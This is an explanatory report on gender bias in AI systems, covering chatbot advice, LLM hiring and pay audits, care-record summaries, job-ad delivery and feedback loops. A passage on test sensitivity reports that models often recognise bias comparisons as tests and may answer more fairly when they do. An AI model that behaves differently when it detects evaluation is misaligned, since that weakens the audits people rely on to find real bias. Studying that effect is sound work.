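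Swapping one person's gender in a romantic dispute also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, which could itself affect the verdict. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 disputes that were clearly not romantic. A female opponent still raised the odds of blame by a factor of about 2 to 4 in all four models. Leniency toward female posters remained significant in three of them.

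The models also rated a woman in the same position as more sympathetic, more reasonable and more harmed than a man, but slightly less in control of the situation. Each difference was about half a point or less on a ten-point scale. The pattern resembles benevolent sexism, but it does not prove that this attitude caused the verdicts.

The harsher verdict is sometimes the right one. The forum's human users had blamed the poster in 44% of the disputes where Llama did so only when the other person was a woman, compared with 17% of the disputes where Llama's verdict stayed the same. In many of the disputes where the verdict changed, the model may have erred by excusing bad behaviour toward a man.

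Popular AI also describes research with smaller or less consistent effects. In one experiment from November 2026, models assigned men 0.16 points more fault than women on a 0-to-7 scale. In another from September, three of ten models showed no gender difference across the relevant moral judgements. The bias is common, but its size depends heavily on the model and the kind of dispute.

### Low rates and large gaps

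OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) studied differences between users on a larger scale. "First-person fairness" means fairness toward the person using the chatbot, rather than toward someone it evaluates, such as a job applicant. The paper argues that people may use chatbots more to create their own CVs than to screen other people's. ABC Color's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos* (2026) reports a study that found gender stereotypes in CVs written by language models.

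ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so OpenAI's researchers submitted the same requests under different first names and compared the replies. They could not replay whole conversations this way, because a different first reply might have led the user to write a different second message. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the differences between names reflected a harmful stereotype.

This low rate is compatible with the large gaps outsiders found, partly because OpenAI's figure covered many kinds of request, while outside auditors choose topics where they expect a problem. Suppose one conversation in 500 is about salary negotiation, and the user's gender changes the advice in 30% of those. An auditor who tests only salary questions will report 30%, while a company that samples all conversations will report 0.06%. Both figures are correct, and the company's rate would still amount to 60,000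 altered answers in 100 million conversations.

The two kinds of study also count different things. A reply that tells a woman to ask for $152,000 contains no stereotype, and a reader who saw only that reply would have no reason to object. The bias appears only in the average of many replies. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* warns that subtle biases could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate even if no single user notices them.

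Names may also be a weak cue, since they only hint at the user's gender, whereas the salary experiment and GAMA-Bench stated it in a full sentence. When Van Koevering and Field varied names two years after OpenAI's study, they also found almost no effect, although the same models responded strongly to style. A test that changes only the name on a message keeps the style the same, so it cannot detect differences caused by style. It also leaves the other person in a dispute unchanged, and that person's gender affected the verdicts much more than the user's did.

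## What happens when software selects, ranks or describes people?

Chatbot users can at least read the biased advice they get, but job applicants seldom see the scores a program gives their CVs, and patients may never read the summaries it writes of their records. Research on such decisions has focused on hiring, where some results show bias against women and others show bias against men.

### Amazon's hiring tool

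In the best-known case, Amazon began building programs in 2014 to rate CVs from one to five stars. According to the Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five people familiar with the project, the company realised by 2015 that the programs favoured men for technical jobs. The programs marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

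The programs learned to favour men, without being instructed to, from ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, mostly by men. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms. The models gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants shared, so other wording mattered more, including verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

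Hiring software can learn to penalize a single word. Suppose, hypothetically, that "women's" appears on 1% of the CVs of people a company hired and 3% of the CVs of people it rejected. A program that compares the two rates will cut an applicant's odds to a third if their CV contains the word, whatever the reasons for the earlier rejections. Amazon made its programs ignore the terms it had identified, but could not rule out that they would use other substitutes for gender.

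Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the programs recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results. The company said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can learn gender from a CV without being given it, though it does not show that any particular woman lost a job.

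### Audits with opposite results

A language model can rate a CV without being trained on a company's past hiring decisions, so its bias may differ from that of Amazon's programs. Researchers usually measure this bias by comparing the model's responses to CVs that are identical except for the name.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested software that searches for suitable CVs instead of grading them. An embedding model turns a whole document into a vector, much as older programs did with single words. The software picks the CVs whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the job description's. Wilson and Caliskan put names on 554 CVs, compared them with 571 job descriptions using three embedding models, and checked which names appeared too often among the closest matches.

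Men's names did better overall, and women's names had a significant advantage in only 11.1% of the tests. The gender gap varied by race. White men and White women were selected at fairly similar rates, while Black women did much better than Black men, whose CVs fared worst of all.

Models that write out a score have tended to favour women. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used the CVs and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and asked eight models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men. The result persisted when they reworded the prompt or left out the interviews, but they ran those checks only on GPT-3.5.

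*JobFair*, a benchmark from 2024, tested ten models on CVs in health care, finance and construction. Seven were biased against men in at least one industry, according to the summary in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark distinguishes "level bias", a difference in average scores, from "spread bias", a difference in how much the scores vary. Spread bias can matter even when the averages are equal. Suppose men and women both average 7 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 for men and 0.5 for women, and an employer interviews everyone who scores above 8. About 16% of the men but only about 2% of the women would get an interview.

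The preference for women was clearest when models had to choose between two people. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models then judged the same pair with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, they chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 models chose women more often than men.

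Position mattered more than gender. The models chose the first candidate on the page 63.5% of the time. Because every pair appeared in both orders, the two percentages determine how often a woman won from each position:

| | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Woman listed first | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| Man listed first | 43.4% | 56.6% |

An employer who listed men first would therefore have seen a preference for men, although the models favoured women on average. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and divided the labels evenly between the genders, the preference for women disappeared.

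### Task, format and model

A bias can look larger or smaller depending on how a model has to answer. When the models Rozado tested rated the same CVs one at a time, women's average advantage was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no single model showed a significant difference. A small preference that rarely changes a score can still decide the choice between two nearly equal candidates.

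Bias also depends on the CV itself. Wilson and Caliskan found that shortening the CVs, which makes the name a larger part of the text, raised the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with copies that had no name. One Gemini model gave a weak CV a lower score when it had a name, whether a man's or a woman's, and one Claude model gave a strong CV a higher score in both cases. DeepSeek's model raised its score for the strong CV only when the name was a woman's. Comparing only men's and women's names would miss the first two effects, because both changed the score in the same direction.

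Models also differ from each other, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found with the largest of these audits. They had 13 models decide whether to invite fictitious candidates for a phone interview, using about 6,000 real American job postings. For each model they compared 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman with the same education and work history. Only pairs in which the two got different answers affect the result:

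gender gap = (pairs where only the man got a call − pairs where only the woman did) / all pairs

| Model | Only the man | Only the woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 1,750 | 827 | 1.92 points toward men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 1,137 | 3,926 | 5.80 points toward women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 819 | 1,016 | 0.41 points toward women |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 1,738 | 1,684 | 0.11 points toward men, may be chance |

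GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the 12 newer models favoured women, usually by less than a percentage point, and two showed no clear gap. A model's decisions can depend on the names even when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4 mini treated the two candidates differently in 7.1% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5 (5.4%), but these differences hurt men and women about equally.

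Gao and colleagues suggest that newer post-training reversed an older bias toward men. This is plausible, since post-training also added women to the Olmo models' stories. However, their evidence for the older bias comes from one model, and other researchers got different results from models of the same name:

| What GPT-3.5 had to do | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|
| Decide on a phone interview (Gao and colleagues) | Men |
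| Rate teaching applications (Gaebler and colleagues) | Women |
| Score CVs in three industries (*JobFair*) | Women |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the task and the applications can also change whether nominally the same model favours men or women. The results in the table are hard to reconcile with the claim that every 2023 model favoured men and every later one favours women.

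The preference for women also appears in Japanese-language tests. Hoffstedde and colleagues converted 60 CVs into the standard Japanese format and asked five models, in Japanese, to score them under 12 male and 12 female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference, while Llama 3.3's was too small to distinguish from chance. The models favoured women both as finance managers and as secretaries, so they were not simply matching candidates to the gender people expect in each job.

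In a September 2026 audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The audit focused on race, so it is only indirect evidence about gender, and it does not rule out gaps as small as those Gao and colleagues found.

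### Better ratings, lower pay

A model can favour women in hiring and still suggest paying them less. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 by asking separately, for each of 120 CVs, how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to recommend hiring women than men with identical CVs, and most rated the women as better qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini suggested lower pay for women on average. Across all industries the difference was under three cents on the dollar, much smaller than the American pay gap.

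Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, investigated where such a pay gap comes from. They made a male and a female version of each of 2,484 CVs, with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in names, titles, pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" and "technical lead" for men and "empathetic" and "people manager" for women. Five older models estimated salaries in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

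To separate the two kinds of cue, the researchers took 300 of the CVs and combined each name with each style of description. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter:

| Model | Effect of a man's name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded descriptions | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |
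| GPT-4o mini | −0.41% (may be chance) | +1.03% | +0.62% |

GPT-4o mini apparently gave higher salary estimates for "technical lead" than for "people manager", regardless of the candidate. An employer might defend that difference because the phrases could describe different work, but it would still lower women's salaries if people use "people manager" more often for women than for men. With the other three models, a man's name also raised the estimate when the descriptions were the same. For the senior role, the name had a clear effect only with Llama.

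The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) describes a related result with Indian job advertisements, in which most of the openly available models recommended equally qualified women for lower-paid roles. The models may use different associations to judge merit and to estimate pay, and post-training may have changed only how they judge merit. These experiments didn't test that explanation. Even so, a company that checked only its tool's ratings would have missed the gap in pay.

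### When the test changes the answer

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models sentences about a person with a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache, and measured how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". They then made small changes to the prompt, adding an instruction or a mention of gender, and calculated how far the probabilities moved:

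shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

If "he" falls from 70% to 40%, "they" rises from 10% to 40% and "she" stays at 20%, the shift is 0.3, because 30% of the probability has moved from "he" to "they". The average shift was around 0.5 for most of the models. When a prompt looked more like a test of gender bias, the models systematically used "he" less and "they" more.

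Gao and Kreiss also reran two earlier benchmarks with slightly altered prompts. One includes questions such as whether women or men prefer a certain subject, and stereotyped answers get a positive score. Adding the words "Gender Bias Test:" at the start of the prompt lowered the score of Flan-T5 XL, an older Google model, from 0.85 to 0.24. The score of the smaller Flan-T5 Large fell from 0.42 to −0.10, which reversed the direction of the bias.

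This weakens reassuring findings the most. If a model gives fairer answers when a prompt mentions gender, a low bias score on such a test is poor evidence that the model will be fair when prompts don't mention it. Comparisons between differently worded prompts, including those in the Olmo studies, also become less certain. A stereotype that appears even when the test is obvious is harder to dismiss, though its exact size may depend on the wording.

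The preference for women in hiring could partly be a reaction to being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a request had been for, without giving any hint, the models identified transparent comparisons as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when candidates varied in quality, as they do in a real pool of applicants. Rozado found that adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen from 56.9% to 58.9%. That increase would fit a reaction to being tested, but it would equally fit the simpler explanation that the extra line made gender clearer.

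Models may have learned from their training data to associate text about gender bias with neutral pronouns. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that models detect when someone is testing them, but the problem for researchers would be the same if they did.

Some results are less fragile. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions and found almost no change in the racial comparison. The change first seemed to be 0.32 points, but the names in the two groups had been attached to different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the change shrank to 0.01. They also let models declare a tie, and the models always did so when the applications were identical except for the names, or when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. A test that forbids ties forces models to make a choice they might not otherwise make.

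### Descriptions of age, illness and character

Hiring audits give both candidates the same experience, but software that writes CVs can introduce a difference before anyone compares the candidates. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT write tens of thousands of CVs for 54 occupations under men's and women's names (*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Nature, 2025). It made the women about 1.6 years younger than the men on average and gave them less work experience. When ChatGPT then rated CVs, it gave older men higher scores.

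The same pattern appears in the media that models learn from. Guilbeault and colleagues analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, along with nine language models. Women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles, most of all in well-paid, high-status jobs, although American census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. In an experiment with 459 people, searching Google for images of occupations strengthened participants' association of women with youth and men with age.

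An age gap of 1.6 years is modest, but it works against the preference for women that the audits found. A model could score a woman slightly above a man with an identical CV and still leave her worse off if it had written her a CV with less work experience.

Summaries raise a similar problem, because a reader who relies on one may never see what it omits. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics studied this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). Rickman took the care records of 617 older people from a London council, made copies with the gender changed, and had language models summarise both versions, which produced 29,616 pairs.

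Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more often and more directly than women's. It used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often in summaries about men. In one case, the summary of an 84-year-old man included a complex medical history and poor mobility, while the version about a woman described her as independent and able to look after herself despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, so summarising with a language model does not inevitably produce one.

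Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary understates her difficulties could get less help. Rickman's experiment measured the summaries, not the decisions, and a social worker who knows the woman might correct the impression. But the experiment used real records, which makes it closer to actual use than most of the hiring audits. The summaries also contained no insult or obvious stereotype that would alert a reader.

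The differences are easier to see in fiction. For *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) submitted 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. The men in the resulting stories had plans and ambitions, while the women had emotions, relationships and people to care for. This small test, published as an opinion article, cannot establish how often each chatbot writes this way. In the Olmo 3 experiment, stories about women resembled each other more than stories about men did, and patterns like these might be what the measure of variety detected.

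### Job advertisements

Software can also affect who applies in the first place. When an employer advertises on Facebook, it can ask to reach adults of any gender, but the platform chooses which of them see the advertisement. It runs an automated auction for each space on a user's screen. In simplified form, an advertisement's value in that auction is

value = the advertiser's bid × the predicted chance that this user will respond

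Suppose a garage bids $10 per click for an advertisement for mechanics, and the system predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Showing the advertisement is then worth 20 cents for a man and 10 cents for a woman. If a rival advertisement is worth 15 cents for everybody, the garage wins every auction to reach men and loses every auction to reach women. Assuming equal numbers of male and female users, a third of the interested people are women, but none of them sees the job. As with the photographs of cooks, a system that always takes the best option turns a moderate difference into an absolute one. A shop that bids more to reach women could produce the same result even if both genders were equally interested in the job.

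Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed in *Discrimination through Optimization* that Facebook's own software could cause such a skew. They bought advertisements with different pictures but the same target audience, and the pictures changed the share of viewers who were men. This happened even when the pictures were too transparent for people to see. Users could not have been reacting to the pictures, so the software must have predicted their interest from the pictures' contents.

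In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness advertised real job vacancies in Britain on Facebook without asking it to favour either gender. Of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics, 96% were men, while 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. Later tests by the group in France and the Netherlands led to complaints by women's rights organisations.

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by gender in how it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, came to a similar conclusion in October 2025 and called the practice indirect discrimination. The term covers a rule or system that appears neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage, so a finding doesn't require intent to exclude women. Neither body is a court or can force Meta to change its system.

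This is stronger evidence of allocative harm than a laboratory audit provides, because the system was in use and women did not see particular vacancies that men saw. It is unknown how many of those women would have applied or got the job.

### What happens in real hiring

The hiring audits are weaker evidence of actual harm. Gaebler and colleagues used applications to a Texas school district that, as far as they know, does not let algorithms evaluate candidates. An employer that does may use a different model or different instructions from those in the audit, or have a recruiter overrule the model.

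Records from real hiring can show whether men and women succeed at different rates. New York City has required annual figures of this kind since July 2023 from employers that use automated tools to screen applicants. The main one is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most successful group

American regulators treat it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate, divided by that of the group selected most often, is 0.8 or lower. By this measure, the gaps in the audits range from trivial to serious. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 invited about 90% of the women and 92% of the men, a ratio of 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku invited about 28% of the women and 22% of the men, a ratio of 0.79, so an employer using the model this way could have had a problem with discrimination against men.

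An impact ratio can't show what causes a gap between men and women, however, because the men and women who apply for a job may differ in their qualifications. A paired test removes that difference but usually takes place outside real hiring. Researchers learn the most when they can apply both methods to the same employer's system. New York's law has produced little data for this so far. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only 19 published audits in its first six months.

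Court cases may reveal more. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination against women, Black people and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true.

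## Do users and later models learn the bias back?

Models absorb bias from people's text, pictures and decisions and pass it on to users. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs also influence the people or data that later shape the system, so a small exaggeration of the bias could grow with each pass.

A model's bias can reach later models through its users. For example, someone sees a model's pictures of engineers, comes to expect more men in that job, and writes, photographs or hires accordingly. A later model then learns from the result. This loop strengthens a bias only if the model's output is more skewed than what users already believe, and if the change in their beliefs lasts and affects what they produce.

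Later models can also learn the bias from their training data, even if no user comes to believe it. A model's stories and pictures end up online, where developers collect them to train the next model. The bias grows if each model exaggerates what it learned and human work in the training data doesn't dilute the exaggeration.

### What people learn from image searches

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, first tested whether a society's gender inequality shows up in its search results. They searched Google Images for "person" in the local languages of 37 countries, and three months later repeated the search for 52 countries. Countries with more gender inequality had more men in the results, with a correlation of about 0.5 both times. Men made up roughly 90% of the people in the Hungarian and Turkish results, half in Iceland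 and Finland, and 30% in Belgium.

To test the link from software back to people, they then showed 130 Americans made-up pages of image results for four unfamiliar trades, such as peruker (a wig maker). For some trades the page had nine men for every woman, and for others it had equal numbers. Participants judged a woman more likely than a man to work in the trade 31% of the time after seeing a mostly male page and 58% of the time after a balanced one. Participants also chose between a male and a female applicant, and the paper's test statistics imply that they picked the woman about 39% of the time after a mostly male page and 64% after a balanced one.

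Most of this difference came from the balanced pages. Participants already assumed that these trades were male, and the mostly male pages barely changed that. In a second experiment, with 137 people, mostly male pages did make the trades seem more male, by about 11 percentage points, while pages with 70% women made them seem less male, by about 32 points.

The experimental design favoured these large effects. Participants knew almost nothing about the trades, so the pictures were nearly their only evidence. They also saw both kinds of page, and a balanced page may look rather female next to one with nine men out of ten. The effect seems smaller for ordinary occupations. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites 2015 research by Kay in which image results shifted people's estimates of the gender split in occupations by about 7%. Vlasceanu and Amodio measured opinions straight after a single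 viewing, so their experiments can't show how long the change lasted.

For *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) ran a search experiment that 423 Americans completed. Participants in one group each looked up 22 familiar occupations on Google Images, those in another did the same on Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

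People who had searched for images gave ratings averaging 0.06 further from neutral than those of the other two groups. This shift is small on a scale two units long, but it was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.62 after image searches and −0.32 after text searches. Reading news text had no measurable effect compared with the control group. One reason is that a photograph of a doctor almost always suggests a gender, which a sentence about a doctor can leave out. Pictures still had more influence than text when both indicated a gender.

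This is the only experiment described here that included a follow-up. Participants took a timed test of how readily they associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. Right after the searches, the image group showed a stronger association than the control group, though not clearly stronger than the text group. Three days later, only the image group still differed from the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive, because psychologists dispute the reliability of such tests. The follow-up did not repeat the occupation ratings, which were the more robust measure.

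The pictures people found were also more skewed towards men than the labour market was. Across 685 occupations, men averaged about 54% of workers in American labour statistics and about 57% of faces in Google Images. The researchers collected those images in August 2020, before today's image generators existed, so the skew came from the pictures that people and companies had put online and from how Google selected them. A feedback loop through image search can therefore occur without generated pictures.

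### Learning from a biased machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closest to showing a complete loop through people. Its main task did not involve gender and, unlike social questions, had a correct answer. Participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

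| Who judged | Sets called "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of 50 people | 53% |
| Neural network trained on their answers | 65% |
| New group of 50 people, before meeting the network | 50% |
| The same people, in the last of six rounds with the network | 61% |

The network amplified a 3-point bias to 15 points, and the second group of people then acquired most of it. They gave their own answer to each set before they saw the network's, so they weren't simply copying. When another group worked with people's answers instead of the network's, that group's judgements did not change significantly.

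The network exaggerated the bias because its examples were unreliable. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a three-point bias added, it reproduced the three points, but when they used random answers with the same bias, it called every set sad. A model that always gives the most likely answer will do this when it has no other evidence.

Trust in the machine added to the effect. Participants who worked with the network but believed its answers came from another person reached only 55% in the last round, so the same biased answers had more influence when people knew they came from an AI.

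Glickman and Sharot tested a social judgement using Stable Diffusion, which drew White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. In an experiment with 100 people, participants repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. The faces showed a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. Between two rounds of choices, participants looked at generated pictures in sets of three, each shown for 1.5 seconds. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the figure fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%.

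That increase combines race and gender. Added together, the published shares for all three groups of men rose from about 54% to 58%, so the effect on gender alone was closer to five points than six. Glickman and Sharot measured the effect in the same session and say further research is needed to find out whether it lasts.

### When models train on their own output

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a bias can grow through data alone. In their model, people label *m* new examples in each round, and the latest version of the system labels another *k*. Developers add both to the old data and train a new version. If each version's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, then the total amplification, after any number of rounds, is at most

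δ × (m + k) / m

When people label half of the new examples, the bias can grow to at most twice the single-step exaggeration. When they label a fifth, the limit is five times. If they label none, the formula gives no limit.

This happens because each new version pushes the bias up by δ, while human examples pull the data back toward where they started. The pull gets stronger as the bias moves further, and growth stops once the two are equal. Bias therefore stays under control if each version is nearly faithful to its data and people keep contributing examples.

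How well a system preserves the proportions in its data depends largely on how it turns probabilities into answers. Always giving the most likely answer exaggerates the majority, as with the cooks of unclear gender. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a collection of pictures of female healthcare workers, two-thirds labelled nurses and the rest doctors, with no visible difference between the two. If a system labels an equal number of new pictures, always choosing the most likely label raises the share of nurses in the combined collection to 83%, while sampling labels according to their probabilities keeps it at two-thirds.

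The 2022 version of *Data Feedback Loops* shows the unstable case in a test with photographs of activities. The photographs came from imSitu, the same collection in which an earlier model had exaggerated the share of women among cooks. In the activities where women were 60–80% of the people shown, they made up 70% of the people in the data and 90% in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds in which the model labelled four-fifths of the new pictures, women's share of the predictions was 97%. When the model labelled only half, the share was still 95%. Activities that leaned toward men became more male at the same time.

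The first model caused 20 of those 27 points before any feedback, so in this experiment the loop made an existing problem worse but was not its main source. The loop also had little room to add more, since a share can't exceed 100%.

Text generators showed a similar contrast. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly retrained GPT-2 and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation. The choice of method should matter for gender bias too, although this count doesn't measure it.

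Some image generators nearly reproduce the gender proportions of their training data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a generator trained on artificial faces, 30% of them female. It produced 32% female faces, slightly closer to an even split.

### Three generations of stories

Suppose women are 40% of the surveyors in stories written by people. A first model learns from these stories, a second learns from the first model's stories, and a third learns from the second's. In one version, each model reproduces women's share from its training text. In another, each model lowers that share by five percentage points. The third version, in the last column, has the same five-point drop, but people wrote half of the training text for the second and third models.

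| Women among the surveyors | Faithful sampling | Five-point exaggeration | Five-point exaggeration, half human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by people | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| First model | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| Second model | 40% | 30% | 32.5% |
| Third model | 40% | 25% | 31.3% |

In the third column, women would disappear after eight generations. In the last column, their share would level off at 30%, ten points below where it started, which matches the formula for a mixture that is half human.

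In practice, exaggeration may accelerate, because it often depends on how skewed the data already are. If all three models generated text at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds each time, women's share would fall from 40% to 31%, then 16%, then 4%.

Faithful sampling also preserves a group's share only on average. If a model writes ten stories about a job in which 20% of workers are women, there is an 11% chance that none of the stories includes a woman, and the next model will have no example to learn from. The risk is greater for smaller groups. If non-binary people appear in 1% of stories, a batch of 100 will leave them out about 37% of the time. Researchers call this gradual loss of rare cases model collapse, and it can erase a group even though no model is biased toward another group.

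### Tests with faces and biographies

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, observed such losses in chains of image models. Each generator learned from its predecessor's pictures, and each classifier from its predecessor's labels. The generators gradually converged on the majority. In a test on celebrity portraits, the classifiers judged attractiveness and the researchers compared men with women. Accuracy fell by 15%, and the disadvantaged group vanished from the generated pictures. These chains ran entirely on artificial data, and mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the collapse considerably.

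In the most direct test with a language model, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*) trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on 27,752 real biographies from 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies and learned from them, for five rounds. The researchers either kept training the same model throughout or trained a fresh copy each round on the previous copy's output. The model wrote the biographies either by completing the openings of real ones or by writing whole ones after seeing three real examples.

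To measure bias, they asked the model to identify the occupation in real biographies it had not seen, choosing between two related jobs such as nurse and physician. The score below summarises how much the model's success differed between men's and women's biographies. A higher number means a larger difference.

| Round | Same model, real openings | Same model, three examples | Fresh copies, real openings | Fresh copies, three examples |
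|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

All 20 later scores are higher than the starting score, which is fairly good evidence that artificial biographies increased the bias. The model also became relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men, in line with existing stereotypes. But the scores did not rise steadily, and the main results have no margins of error, so the differences between neighbouring rounds may be noise.

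When the same model was trained repeatedly on biographies it had written after being shown three examples, its bias score ended almost where it began, but the model had not recovered. Its score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would achieve, and it correctly identified fewer occupations overall. A model that has lost much of its knowledge may treat men and women more equally simply because it does badly on both.

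Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before a model visibly deteriorates. The first round with real openings supports this, since the same model's general knowledge score hardly moved while the gender gap grew. Other measures of bias disagreed with each other. One that compares the probabilities a model assigns to various stereotypes doubled over the five rounds, while the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over alternatives ended slightly lower than it started. The model has only half a billion parameters and was trained on a single kind of unfiltered text, so a large chatbot trained on a mixture of sources might behave quite differently.

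### Where the chain breaks off

Laboratory experiments have shown each step of the feedback loop separately. Models exaggerate biased data, people absorb bias from pictures and from a machine's answers, and models trained on artificial data can become more biased. But none of these experiments tracked bias from a model to people and then into another model. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on one group's answers and exposed a second group to it, but did not train another network on the second group's answers. The hiring decisions in Vlasceanu and Amodio's research were hypothetical, so they changed no workplace and did not affect later search results.

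Taori and Hashimoto simplify the data loop by assuming that all of a model's outputs return as training data, at a constant rate. In practice, people choose which outputs to publish. They will weaken the loop if they discard pictures that look clichéd, and strengthen it if they prefer pictures that match their expectations.

They also assume that the human examples stay the same, so they leave out any interaction between the two loops. In the invented stories about surveyors, human text keeps women's share from falling below 30% only because women remain 40% of the surveyors people write about. If readers absorbed the models' bias and that figure fell to 35%, the floor would drop to 25%. The formula would still limit the distance from the new human text, but not from the original.

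A society-wide loop is therefore still an inference, though a plausible one given how many people see these outputs. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images are in circulation. But the effects on people were mostly modest, and only one experiment followed participants for as long as three days. People also meet real surveyors and managers, which may correct what they learned from the pictures.

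### A loop can spread a correction

The same mechanisms can also reduce error and bias. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 when they worked with an accurate algorithm, while a biased one pushed their estimates toward its own mistake. The two influences were equally strong, but participants believed that the accurate algorithm had affected them more. Vlasceanu and Amodio's balanced pages made people less likely to assume that someone in an unfamiliar trade was a man.

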